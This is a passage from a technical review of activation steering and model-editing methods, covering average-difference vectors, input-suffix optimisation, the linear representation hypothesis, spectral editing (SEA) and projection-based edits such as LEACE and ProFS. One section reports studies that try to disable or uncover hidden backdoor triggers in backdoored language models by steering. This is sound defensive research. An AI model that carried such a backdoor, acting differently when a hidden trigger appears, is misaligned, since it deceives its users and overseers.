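To flip the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews, they fitted a vector to each of 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, subtracted one group's average from the other's, and added the difference to the vectors of new reviews. This did about as well as several systems that learn a special-purpose encoder, and remained competitive with 10 reviews per class. But the output did not change smoothly with steering strength. At strengths 0.5 and 1, "the taste is excellent!" was unchanged. At 1.5 it became a repetitive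 string about bitter taste, and at 2 it became "the taste is unpleasant."

*COLD-Steer* (2026) also works from a few examples, but computes a different shift for each new input. It estimates how the input's activations would change if the model took one ordinary training step on the examples. It sums the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights θ over N examples to get g, then runs the input through the model twice, with weights θ and θ + εg, where ε is one millionth. The shift is the difference between the two activations multiplied by −η/(εN), where η, the learning rate of the hypothetical training step, sets the shift's size. The method requires N backward passes in advance, storage for a gradient as large as the model, and an extra forward pass when the model runs.

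Only testing on fresh material can show whether a fitted vector has captured more than its examples. *ChainSearch* (2026), a study of a synthetic reasoning task, tests this at two levels. It freezes the model and optimises one added vector to make the tokens of the final answer more probable, with the model's own earlier text held fixed. It first measures loss on validation data and keeps the vector with the lowest loss. It then has the steered model write new responses and checks whether the answers are correct. The second check is harder because the model has to produce the answer itself, without being fed the correct tokens one at a time.

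A held-out test can still be too easy if it resembles the training data. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used 48,000 training rows, far more than any set of contrastive pairs described so far, to fit a vector of 2,048 numbers to a task in which a model reads four integers and predicts a number. The vector worked on new integers from the same distribution but failed on altered inputs. One alteration only spelled the integers out as English words, which left the correct answers unchanged. A student model whose weights had been trained lost less performance on the altered inputs. So even a large training set does not guarantee that a vector captures the intended behavior, though a few examples may be enough if they happen to isolate it.

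### Vectors with no examples of the behaviour

Steering can also work without any examples if another source supplies the direction. Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates an activation into the words it makes the model more likely to say. Running the lens in reverse turns a few words related to a concept into a steering vector. On Qwen3-1.7B, this worked well for simple behaviours such as writing in capitals. For behaviours that a few words cannot capture, Makwana found the vectors brittle and prone to causing hallucinations. The method also relies on a lens that others had already fitted to this model.

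Steering directions can also come from the model's own weights. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is, so its output vector is a steering vector that the model already uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that these vectors steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods do. Using them requires finding the right neuron, but no labelled pairs or fitting. To find the neuron, Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a similarity search, which worked from the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions and lens readings.

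### Optimising the input

A prompt also changes activations, so one could search for an input that has the same effect as a steering vector. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar (2026) did this to make a model answer English questions in German. The method still needs a dataset, because Akar first built an ordinary average-difference vector from German and English versions of the Dolly instruction set, and then searched for a suffix, a string of 20 tokens placed after the prompt, that would reproduce the vector's effect.

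The search looks at the few template tokens that sit between every prompt and the reply. Let t be the activation at one of these tokens after adding the steering vector, and a(s) the activation at the same token when the prompt carries suffix s and no vector. The loss is

L(s) = Σ ‖a(s) − t‖²

summed over the template tokens and four layers. Tokens are discrete, so gradient descent cannot adjust them directly. At each step the algorithm uses gradients to list 256 promising replacements for each position, tries 512 suffixes that each change one token, and keeps the best. After 250 steps it has tried 128,000 suffixes for a single prompt.

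On Gemma-2-2B, adding the original vector at the template tokens produced German answers to 90% of 30 test prompts, and suffixes optimised for each prompt reached 86.7%. An older form of the suffix search, which ignores activations and only makes a fixed German opening sentence more probable, reached 36.7%. On Qwen3-1.7B the gap between the two searches was smaller, 96.7% against 83.3%. Akar tried only one opening sentence, so a better one might narrow the gap further.

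Akar then reversed the process, using inputs instead of contrastive texts to recover a vector. For each of the 30 prompts, Akar subtracted the activations without the suffix from those with it, then averaged the differences. The recovered vector produced German 66.7% of the time at strength 1 and 80% at strength 2. Steering each prompt with the difference from its own suffix did worse, at 50% and 63.3%, presumably because averaging cancels the peculiarities of single suffixes. These pairs required no German answers, but the suffixes came from a vector that did, and Akar tested the average on the same 30 prompts used to compute it. The experiment shows that a vector's effect survives conversion into text and back, but the method doesn't reduce the total data needed.

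One suffix shared by many prompts gives a fairer view of generalisation. Akar optimised a single string on 20 prompts and tried it on 30 others:

| Model | Training prompts answered in German | New prompts answered in German |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 90% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95% | 80% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | 96.7% |

The Gemma suffix produced German only 5% of the time in the larger Gemma-2-9B. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix as readable text halfway through the search, the final suffix produced German 96.7% of the time on new prompts and 100% of the time in the larger model. It matched the target activations about as closely as the original suffix, so suffixes with a similar fit can generalise very differently.

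### One direction, four tasks

Researchers often take a vector that steers reliably as evidence that the model represents the concept as that direction. This inference relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tested two properties that Chris Olah of Anthropic had included in the hypothesis in 2024: scaling a direction up or down makes its concept more or less intense, and adding two directions combines their concepts.

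Hewitt fitted vectors by gradient descent to make wanted texts more likely, with a KL penalty, using common language models and steering goals such as negative sentiment. In the first experiment, Hewitt found a single direction v that steered the model towards a different task, and only that task, at each of four strengths. In the second, he found vectors v₁ and v₂ that each steered well for their own task, but whose sum steered for an unrelated third task.

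A toy network shows how this can happen. Let α be the activation's coordinate along v, and let relu(x) equal x when x is positive and zero otherwise, as in a simple neuron. Three neurons can compute

b(α) = relu(α − 1) − 2 relu(α − 2) + relu(α − 3)

which is zero up to α = 1, rises to 1 at α = 2, returns to zero at α = 3 and stays there. Put four such bumps at α = 2, 4, 6 and 8 and connect each to a different behaviour, and one direction steers four tasks at four strengths. The sums misbehave as well. Adding 2v triggers the first behaviour and adding 4v the second, but adding both gives 6v, which triggers the third. A real model has many thousands of neurons in each layer after the edit, so an optimiser has a lot of room to find vectors like these.

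Success at one strength therefore supports only the claim that the model behaves as intended when v is added at that strength to prompts like those tested. If v is the concept, adding more of v should also produce more of the concept, and v should keep its meaning when added alongside other vectors. Both take little effort to check. The first requires testing a range of strengths and scoring several behaviours, not just the target, because a test that scores only negative sentiment would miss the other three tasks.

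### The case for the linear view

Hewitt accepts that steering by addition works, that linear probes (classifiers that read a concept off an activation along one direction) also work, and that models learn many concepts in a form that is easy to read out. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* formally defines linear representation in two ways, one for the space of output words and one for the space of inputs, and proves that the first connects to probing and the second to steering.

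Hewitt reads Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) as separating a strong hypothesis, that all features are linear, from a weak one, that some are. Csordás, Potts and colleagues found a counterexample to the strong version in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, where small recurrent networks marked each position in a sequence by the magnitude of a token's representation rather than its direction. Hewitt's experiments extend the problem to ordinary language models, but Hewitt agrees that some directions could still be truly linear.

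The best reply from the linear view is that Hewitt searched for odd vectors. An optimiser adjusting thousands of numbers to meet four targets can produce activations that never occur when the model runs unsteered, and the way later layers process them may be poor evidence of how they handle ordinary text. Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to call average-difference vectors more natural, since averages in high-dimensional space are strange too. Hewitt also cites comparisons in which vectors fitted by gradient descent steered better, and asks anyone who relies on naturalness to define it.

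One possible definition would require the coordinate along v to rise and fall with the concept in unsteered text. There is roughly that kind of evidence for neurons, whose output directions the model does use. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when the prompt asks about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote a certain Gospel, so its output direction means the same thing in two prompts that have little in common.

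This is good evidence that many directions have stable meanings in normal use, but successful steering doesn't show that a particular vector is one of them. A concept stored as a direction also may not be linearly readable. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats linear storage and linear readout as separate claims. If only k of m possible features are active at a time, classical results show that a network can store all of them in a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k), provided the decoder can be nonlinear.

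### Six questions and sixteen backdoored models

A direction that is useful for reading a model's activations may not be useful for controlling its behaviour. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model displays only when its input contains a trigger, provide an example. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering. They built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work to make probes for such models. It worked no better than random directions, and no single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model.

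Six examples may simply have been too few. By the error formula for averages, the average of six pairs has a cosine of 0.82 with the true average when the noise ratio r is 3, but only 0.41 when r is 30. More questions might not have helped. Suppose a probe reads the coordinate along u, while the model's later layers read the coordinate along w, which determines whether the model misbehaves. Adding αu changes the coordinate along w by α(uᵀw), which is zero if u and w are perpendicular, even if u predicts misbehaviour well. Harabor and colleagues did better with a direction built from the trigger, which suggests that steering can affect these backdoors, but someone checking a suspicious model would not know the trigger.

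Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the backdoored action was known but the trigger was not. They learned vectors that made the model perform the action without the trigger, then compared these vectors with the features of a sparse autoencoder to try to identify the trigger. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A vector can therefore produce an action without revealing what normally triggers it.

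Comparing the steering vector with random vectors of the same length tests whether its direction matters. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so it contains almost nothing of the intended concept. If the random vectors work as well, the effect comes from disturbing the model and not from the examples. The number of random directions limits how strong the evidence can be, because a chosen direction that is no better than random still has a one in 20 chance of beating 19 random ones.

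Showing that a vector captures the behaviour requires testing it on held-out tasks that differ from the examples in wording and format, as the spelled-out integers did. Ideally, the tests also cover behaviours that the vector should not change. Beating random directions is not enough, since a vector fitted to one sentence would easily beat them at producing that sentence.

Experiments need a separate check for whether steering damages the model's output, and multiple-choice questions are a poor one. Harabor and colleagues found that these benchmarks can miss harm to a model's written answers. A multiple-choice test usually compares the probabilities of a few given options, so the model can pass as long as the right option stays the most probable. A written answer requires hundreds of token choices in a row, and each becomes part of the input for the next. If steering gave every token a 1%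 chance of ruining the text, a one-token answer would be intact 99% of the time and a 200-token answer 13% of the time.

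## Spectral editing: projections from singular value decomposition

In *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built projections from pairs of good and bad answers and reported a noticeable gain from only 25 pairs. Their closed-form method, spectral editing of activations (SEA), keeps the parts of an activation that vary together with the model's activations on good answers and removes those that vary together with its activations on bad ones. SEA computes the projections from covariances rather than by gradient descent, which can fit a vector closely to a few texts and still miss the behaviour. However, a projection computed this way has many more numbers to estimate than an average does.

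### From demonstrations to two projections

SEA starts from n prompts, each with a positive completion, such as a factual answer, and a negative one, such as a hallucinated answer. Qiu and colleagues call a prompt with a completion a demonstration. The model processes each prompt with the positive completion, with the negative completion and alone. Each time, SEA records the MLP's output at the last token in every layer to be edited. This gives a positive activation h⁺, a negative activation h⁻ and a neutral activation h, which represents what the model does by default.

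Two cross-covariance matrices record how the neutral activations vary with each of the other sets:

Ω⁺ = (1/n) Σ h h⁺ᵀ

Ω⁻ = (1/n) Σ h h⁻ᵀ

The sums run over the n prompts. Both formulas assume that the activations average to zero. In LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, which Qiu and colleagues used for most of their tests, each matrix is 4,096 by 4,096.

The SVD of Ω⁺ yields directions in the space of neutral activations, ranked by how strongly they vary with the positive activations. The method keeps the top k directions, where k is the smallest number whose squared singular values make up at least a threshold share K of the total. For example, if the singular values are 10, 3 and 1, their squares are 100, 9 and 1, so the first direction accounts for 90.9% of the total and the first two for 99.1%. A threshold of K = 99% therefore keeps two directions, while K = 99.8% keeps all three.

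The kept directions become the columns of a matrix U⁺, and the positive projection is P⁺ = U⁺U⁺ᵀ. For the negative matrix Ω⁻, SEA finds the leading directions by the same rule, but discards them and puts all the others into U⁻. The negative projection P⁻ = U⁻U⁻ᵀ therefore removes the leading directions. The experimenter tunes K and the number of layers.

### Editing one activation

While the model runs, code applies both projections to the MLP's output in each of the last L layers, at every token of the prompt and the answer, and adds the two results. Take a model of width two and an MLP output of z = (3, 1). Suppose that the positive projection keeps the direction (1, 0) and the negative projection keeps (1, −1)/√2. Then:

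- P⁺z = (3, 0).
- The coordinate of z along (1, −1)/√2 is (3 − 1)/√2 = √2, so P⁻z = √2 × (1, −1)/√2 = (1, −1).
- The sum is (4, −1).

The sum is easier to understand in another form. Let N be the projection onto the discarded negative directions, so that P⁻ = I − N. Then

P⁺z + P⁻z = z + P⁺z − Nz

In the example, N projects onto (1, 1)/√2, so Nz = (2, 2), and (3, 1) + (3, 0) − (2, 2) = (4, −1) as before. SEA therefore adds to z its projection onto the positive subspace and subtracts its projection onto the negative one. This doubles the component of z along a direction that is a leading singular direction only in Ω⁺ and removes the component along one that is leading only in Ω⁻. The component does not change if the direction is leading in both matrices or in neither.

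The last step rescales the result. If zₜ,ᵢ is coordinate i of the original activation at token t, and sₜ,ᵢ is the same coordinate of the sum, the edited value is

z′ₜ,ᵢ = sₜ,ᵢ × √(Σₜ zₜ,ᵢ²) / √(Σₜ sₜ,ᵢ²)

Each coordinate is multiplied by its own factor, which restores its overall size across the T tokens of the text. With a single token, every coordinate returns exactly to its size before the edit, and only its sign can differ. For example, rescaling turns (4, −1) into (3, −1). With a second token, whose activation is (1, 2), the coordinates of each token no longer have to return to their exact old sizes.

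| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Sum of the two projections | (4, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Rescaled, each token alone | (3, −1) | (1, 2) |
| Rescaled, both tokens together | (3.14, −2) | (0.39, 1) |

Rescaling the tokens together multiplies the first coordinate by √10/√16.25 = 0.78 and the second by √5/√1.25 = 2. Each coordinate keeps its total size across the tokens, but the edit has moved some of it from one token to another. The second token now has a much smaller first coordinate, although editing that token alone would have left it unchanged.

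This makes the edit at one token depend on the rest of the text. Software that generates text usually stores its results for earlier tokens and processes only the newest one. If it applied the formula to that token alone, the edit could only flip signs, so following the formula requires running totals over the earlier tokens. When the model scores a multiple-choice answer, it processes the whole text at once. The sums then include the end of the answer, so later tokens slightly alter the activations that predict its beginning, which never happens in an unedited model. This effect is probably small in these tests, because the prompts contain several worked examples and are much longer than the answers.

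The rescaling also prevents folding the whole edit into the weights, because the scale factors change with every text. A fixed matrix could replace only the sum P⁺ + P⁻.

### The rank limit

A sum of n products of the form h h⁺ᵀ has rank at most n. With 25 demonstrations, Ω⁺ has at most 25 nonzero singular values, so the positive projection keeps at most 25 of 4,096 dimensions. The threshold K may keep fewer, since Qiu and colleagues found that the singular values decay roughly exponentially. Used alone, the positive projection would remove almost all of the MLP's output. Even with 2,000 demonstrations, it keeps fewer than half of the dimensions.

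The negative projection, by contrast, deletes at most 25 dimensions and keeps at least 4,071. When SEA adds the two projections, the negative one supplies nearly all of the original activation, and the positive one only strengthens a few directions within it.

The edit is more limited than those two counts suggest. The columns of Ω⁺ and Ω⁻ are all weighted sums of the n neutral activations, so the leading directions of both matrices lie in the space those activations span. With 25 demonstrations, P⁺z − Nz can change z only within that 25-dimensional space, although the rescaling afterwards spreads small changes over the other coordinates.

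An ablation, in which the experimenters remove or alter one part of a method at a time, fits this account. The scores are TruthfulQA MC1 for LLaMA-2-Chat-7B:

| Version | MC1 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 39.41 |
| Unedited model | 36.96 |
| Average of the two projections, no rescaling | 35.86 |
| Positive and negative roles reversed | 35.13 |
| Negative projection only | 34.88 |
| Positive projection only | 26.56 |

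The positive projection alone did the most damage, as expected from an edit that discards over half of the dimensions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that averaging the two projections failed because it disrupts the correlations between activations. A more specific reason is that the average is half of their sum, so in each edited layer it halves the MLP's output in every direction that neither projection singles out. Qiu and colleagues did not test the plain sum, so the table does not show how much this halving contributes.

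When there are fewer demonstrations than dimensions, raising K to 100% normally makes P⁺ and N both project onto the whole of the shared space, so P⁺z and Nz cancel and the edit vanishes. SEA can change the model only because a lower K cuts off the weaker directions and the two matrices rank the directions differently. When Qiu and colleagues varied K from 95% to 99.99%, scores peaked around 99.5% and then fell. They attribute the fall to noise in the extra directions, but the edit would also be shrinking towards zero.

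The choice of token gives similar evidence. When the activations came from a random token or an average over the whole text, SEA left the MC1 score at 36.96, the same as the unedited model's. Most tokens belong to the prompt, which is identical in both texts of a pair. A model that reads from left to right computes the same activation for a prompt token whatever answer follows, so Ω⁺ and Ω⁻ are nearly equal and the edit almost cancels out.

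### What SEA takes from a pair

SEA and the average-difference vector use different information from the same pairs. Let δ = h⁺ − h⁻ be the difference for one pair. Subtracting the two matrices gives

Ω⁺ − Ω⁻ = (1/n) Σ h δᵀ

Suppose every pair has the same difference, the idealised case in which averaging works perfectly. If the neutral activations average to zero, the sum on the right is also zero, so the two matrices are equal and SEA does nothing. With centred data, SEA responds only to the part of δ that is correlated with h across prompts. All such variation counts as noise in the error formula for average-difference vectors.

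If the averages are not subtracted, the average difference does enter the calculation, multiplied by the average neutral activation. But SEA uses only the directions on the neutral side of each SVD and discards the directions in which the positive activations vary. It therefore strengthens or weakens parts of the activation that are already there, rather than moving the activation towards where good answers lie.

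SEA might therefore suit behaviours where the desired change depends on the prompt. But a covariance matrix is harder to estimate than an average, and the number of demonstrations required for stable estimates of its leading directions depends on the gaps between its singular values. When two singular values are nearly equal, the estimated directions can be different mixtures of the two true directions from one sample to the next.

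### Results on truthfulness

For the truthfulness tests, Qiu and colleagues took their demonstrations from HaluEval, a collection of questions with factual and hallucinated answers, and tested on TruthfulQA. An appendix names BBQ as the source of the demonstrations, but the name of the projection file in their released code confirms that it was HaluEval. Using a different dataset for testing makes this a stricter test than the usual split of one dataset.

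All rows in the next table use LLaMA-2-Chat-7B with a few worked examples in its prompt. LoRA fine-tuning used the same data as SEA. DoLa compares the predictions of different layers, and induce-then-contrast decoding (ICD) compares the model's predictions with those it makes when a prompt induces it to hallucinate. The column for open-ended answers gives the share that were both truthful and informative, and the last column gives the average time per sample.

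| Method | MC1 | MC2 | Open-ended | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 36.96 | 54.68 | 33.29 | 4.90 |
| LoRA, 1,000 demonstrations | 35.74 | 54.61 | 42.59 | 5.16 |
| LoRA, 2,000 demonstrations | 35.01 | 54.24 | 42.35 | 5.04 |
| Inference-time intervention | 37.01 | 54.66 | – | 5.82 |
| DoLa | 32.97 | 60.84 | – | 5.60 |
| ICD, prompt version | 37.87 | 57.77 | – | 9.67 |
| SEA, 1,000 demonstrations, K = 99%, 4 layers | 38.31 | 55.27 | 35.25 | 5.08 |
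| SEA, 2,000 demonstrations, K = 99.8%, 21 layers | 39.41 | 57.15 | 33.66 | 5.93 |

SEA had the highest MC1, at 39.41, a gain of 2.45 points or 20 more correct answers. DoLa and ICD scored higher than SEA on MC2. On open-ended answers, the SEA setting with the best MC1 gained only 0.37 points over the unedited model, and LoRA scored almost nine points higher than that setting. LoRA's lead came mostly from informativeness. With 2,000 demonstrations, 92% of its answers were informative, compared with 68% for SEA. SEA's answers were more often truthful, at 50.7% compared with 47.5% for LoRA.

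Editing 21 layers raised the score to 39.41 but took 21% longer than running the unedited model, slightly slower than inference-time intervention. Editing four layers scored 38.31 with a slowdown of only 3.67%. The paper's introduction reports the rise to 39.41 together with the 3.67% slowdown, although they come from different settings. The 21-layer edit is slower than inference-time intervention partly because it requires more arithmetic. Adding a vector takes 4,096 additions per token and layer, whereas multiplying by one full projection matrix takes 16.8 million multiplications.

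Computing the projections offline took 140 seconds with the smaller number of demonstrations and 152 seconds with the larger, while LoRA took 299 and 1,190 seconds.

Reversing the roles of the positive and negative answers lowered MC1 to 35.13, which is 15 fewer correct answers than the unedited model gave. This is the best evidence that the labels matter. The reversed edit uses the same data and the same kind of operation, so if the edits only disturbed the model in a general way, both should have moved the score in the same direction. The choice of layers also mattered. Editing only the top three layers gave 38.43, and editing only the bottom three gave 36.23.

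The gain was much smaller in the other models. MC1 rose by 0.3 points in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and by 0.1 points, or about one question, in the 70-billion-parameter version. In two Gemma models and Mistral 7B, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 0.8 points. MC1 rose in every model tested, but MC2 fell slightly in both larger LLaMA models, although Qiu and colleagues describe the results as improvements across all the models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) re-tested the method in *IDEEA* with a different score and different prompts, and also found large differences between models.

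Combining goals weakened the edit. When Qiu and colleagues computed one pair of linear projections from pooled demonstrations of truthfulness and fairness, MC1 was 36.84, slightly below the unedited model's score. Pooling changes the covariances that determine which directions rank highest, so adding demonstrations of a second behaviour can displace directions that helped with the first.

### The non-linear version

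The linear version raised accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, only from 43.02% to 43.80% on questions where the context settles the answer. Qiu and colleagues suspected that the activations for biased and unbiased answers are not linearly separable, so they added a non-linear step.

This version first passes each coordinate of the activations through a function φ. It computes the covariances, the SVDs and the projections on the transformed values, edits them, and then applies an inverse of φ to return to ordinary activations. The most successful choice was the squared exponential:

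φ(z) = exp(−z² / 2a²)

where a is an adjustable width. To see how this could help, suppose that a behaviour appears when a coordinate is near 0 and disappears when it is near 2 or −2. No threshold on z separates the two cases. With a = 1, φ gives 1 in the first case and 0.14 in the second, so a threshold on φ(z) does.

But φ has no true inverse, because it gives the same value for 2 and −2. The paper instead uses −2a² log φ, with a floor under φ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero or a negative number. The printed formula returns z², which loses the original sign. With a = 1, for example, it returns 4 for both z = 2 and z = −2. Taking the square root would recover the size but not the sign. The rescaling would not restore the sign either, because its factors are always positive. An implementation could copy the signs from the unedited activation, but the published method includes no such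 step. An edited value above 1, which is outside the range of φ, causes a different error. Its logarithm is positive, so the formula returns a negative number whatever the original sign was.

Qiu and colleagues also tried two functions that preserve signs. Tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, while ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and compresses negative ones. Both have inverses only within a limited range, so an edited value outside that range has to be moved to the nearest valid point, which loses information.

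The table below shows the BBQ results for LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, with 1,000 demonstrations for SEA. Higher is better for accuracy, and lower is better in the other columns.

| Method | Accuracy | Stereotyped answers | Bias score | "Unknown" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 43.02 | 52.0 | 5.8 | 19.6 |
| LoRA | 44.72 | 40.4 | 4.3 | 27.0 |
| SEA, linear | 43.80 | 51.9 | 6.1 | 18.5 |
| SEA, ELU | 46.57 | 52.6 | 8.1 | 14.3 |
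| SEA, tanh | 48.06 | 51.8 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| SEA, squared exponential | 56.17 | 42.6 | 2.0 | 8.1 |

The bias score measures how often the model picks a biased answer when it does not answer "unknown". The column for stereotyped answers covers questions whose correct answer goes against a stereotype. Tanh and ELU raised accuracy but worsened the bias score, so their gains came largely from fewer "unknown" replies. Only the squared exponential improved all four figures, though LoRA gave fewer stereotyped answers and had higher accuracy in five of the 11 bias categories, including age and nationality.

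Each question has three answers, so guessing would score about 33%. On questions about gender identity, the unedited model scored 8%, and the squared-exponential edit raised this to 29%, still below chance. Mistral 7B scored 94.6% without editing, and the non-linear edit added 1.1 points. LLaMA-2 models that did badly on the task gained more, with increases of 13.2 points at 7 billion parameters, 7.5 at 13 billion and 12.2 at 70 billion. When a model does badly on the task, an edit can raise accuracy by correcting a tendency in how the model chooses among the options, which may have little to do with bias.

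The non-linear edit also had serious side effects. The table shows percentage scores on six other tests. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text, Natural Questions tests factual knowledge, GSM8K and MathQA test mathematics, and ToxiGen tests how well a model recognises toxic statements.

| Test | Unedited | Linear, truthfulness | Linear, fairness | Non-linear, fairness |
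|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.78 | 57.08 | 57.78 | 51.93 |
| Natural Questions | 22.83 | 22.16 | 22.74 | 14.90 |
| GSM8K | 22.44 | 22.67 | 21.91 | 20.92 |
| MathQA | 31.69 | 31.36 | 31.62 | 30.05 |
| MMLU | 46.45 | 46.75 | 46.35 | 45.30 |
| ToxiGen | 51.17 | 49.60 | 52.55 | 56.38 |

The linear edits changed little. The non-linear edit lowered the score by 5.85 points on HellaSwag and 7.92 on Natural Questions. The Natural Questions drop is about a third of the unedited model's score, which is hard to reconcile with the description of the effect on other abilities as "limited". The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell by only 1.15 points, so testing on MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage. Qiu and colleagues attribute the losses to the imperfect inverse, and the lost signs would be enough to explain them.

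They also tested whether the fairness edit carried over to CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences in which one is stereotyped. The unedited model gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability in 64.2% of pairs, compared with 64.1% after the linear edit and 58.0% after the non-linear edit. A score of 50% could mean that a model is unbiased or that it is too damaged to tell the sentences apart. The non-linear edit also lowered the score on HellaSwag, which likewise compares the probabilities of texts, so some of the apparent improvement could come from damage. Running the non-linear edit with the positive and negative answers exchanged would help separate these explanations, but the published reversal test covers only the linear edit on TruthfulQA.

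### What 25 demonstrations establish

To test data efficiency, Qiu and colleagues computed the projections from different numbers of demonstrations, up to 2,000 for truthfulness and 1,500 for fairness. With 25 demonstrations, the edited LLaMA-2-Chat-7B scored higher than the unedited model on both TruthfulQA and BBQ, and scores generally kept rising as they added more. The rank limit confines an edit from 25 demonstrations to 25 dimensions, but such an edit can still change which answer is most probable.

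The result shows that the effect begins early, but not that 25 demonstrations give most of it. The paper plots the low end of the curve without giving a figure for the gain at 25. For truthfulness, the full gain is 2.45 points, so with an edit that achieved half of it, the model would answer about ten more questions correctly. If the edit corrected 30 answers and spoiled 20, the standard error of the net change would be about √50, or seven questions, and chance could easily produce a gain of ten. The paper's significance tests cover the settings with 1,000 demonstrations or more. A convincing test at 25 would measure how much the score varies across many different sets of demonstrations, as Braun did for average-difference vectors.

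The figure of 25 demonstrations also understates the data used, starting with the fact that 25 demonstrations contain 50 labelled examples. For the main truthfulness result, Qiu and colleagues chose K and the number of layers by two-fold cross-validation on TruthfulQA, using all 817 test questions and their labelled answers. Someone with only 25 demonstrations of a new behaviour would have no such set for choosing K. The choice matters because too high a threshold makes the edit vanish and too low a threshold discards useful directions. On BBQ, the demonstrations came from the same dataset as the test questions and used the same prompt format.

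The curve also does not compare SEA with other methods given the same amount of data. LoRA appears only with 1,000 and 2,000 demonstrations, and average-difference vectors, which can be nearly stable with a few dozen pairs when the noise is low, have no curve. The experiment therefore supports the claim that SEA can work with little data, but provides no evidence that it needs less than average-difference vectors do.

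## ProFS: a projection written into the weights

SEA's edit cannot go into a model's weights in full, but a fixed projection can. Let W be the last matrix of an MLP, x the vector of neuron values that it multiplies, and P the projection onto the unwanted directions. Then

(I − P)(Wx) = ((I − P)W)x

The left side edits the MLP's output at every token. The right side multiplies the two matrices once, in advance, and replaces W with the result. For example, let P project onto u = (0.6, 0.8), let W have the columns (2, 1) and (1, 0), and let x = (1, 1). Then Wx = (3, 1), and removing its component along u leaves (1.44, −1.08). Removing that component from each column of W first gives (0.8, −0.6) and (0.64, −0.48), which sum to the same vector.

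The new matrix is the same size as the old one, so the edit adds no computation per token. But an operator can't switch it off for one request or change its strength while the model runs, and has to load the old weights to get the old behaviour back.

Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, used this equivalence to make language models less toxic. They compare their closed-form method, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO fine-tunes a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, measured against the original model's probabilities.

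### Earlier projections that erase a concept

ProFS belongs to a line of work on deleting a concept from activations. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from 2020, trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the directions the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier. Belrose and colleagues used INLP to erase parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model. After 20 rounds, it had deleted 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than always guessing the most common one. Their own method, introduced in *LEACE* (2023), deleted 17 dimensions.

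LEACE comes with an exact guarantee. After the edit, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any nonnegative loss that is convex in the prediction. Belrose and colleagues proved that this holds if and only if every class has the same average activation, or equivalently if every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label. Among all affine edits with this property, LEACE changes the activations least in expected squared length. For a concept with two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the edit is

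h′ = h − v × vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where v is the difference between the class averages and μ is the overall average. If μ is zero and Σ is the identity, this becomes the ordinary removing projection along v, a special case that *MidSteer* (2026) proves.

The guarantee covers only linear predictors and average losses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank two groups better than chance when their averages are equal. Suppose the score is always 0 in one group, while in the other it is 1 two thirds of the time and −2 otherwise. Both groups average zero, but a random member of the second group outranks a member of the first two times in three. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they may recover information that a linear classifier cannot. Estimating Σ also takes data. Belrose and colleagues fitted LEACE on about 4.2 million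 tokens, labeled by an automatic tagger, to erase part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA and Pythia models.

### How ProFS builds its projection

ProFS does not estimate Σ and makes no comparable guarantee. It starts from pairs that Lee and colleagues had generated in 2024. Both texts in a pair share an opening from Wikipedia, and a text generator steered towards toxicity wrote one of the continuations. For each layer in the chosen range, ProFS then takes four steps:

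1. It runs both texts of each pair through the model and records one activation per text, tᵢ for the toxic text and cᵢ for the clean one. The difference tᵢ − cᵢ becomes row i of a matrix D₀, which has n rows and d columns.
2. It averages the clean activations to get μ and deletes the component of every row along μ, which gives D = D₀(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²). If μ points along (0, 1), for example, the row (3, 4) becomes (3, 0).
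3. It computes the SVD of D and takes the k right singular vectors v₁, …, vₖ with the largest singular values. They define P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vₖvₖᵀ.
4. It replaces W with (I − P)W.

The second step, which Uppaal and colleagues call centring, keeps the average difference between toxic and clean texts, apart from any part along μ. Ordinary centring would subtract the average row and so discard that difference. If every pair had the same difference, v₁ would point along it, and ProFS with k = 1 would remove the average-difference direction. When the differences vary, the SVD also finds the directions in which they vary most.

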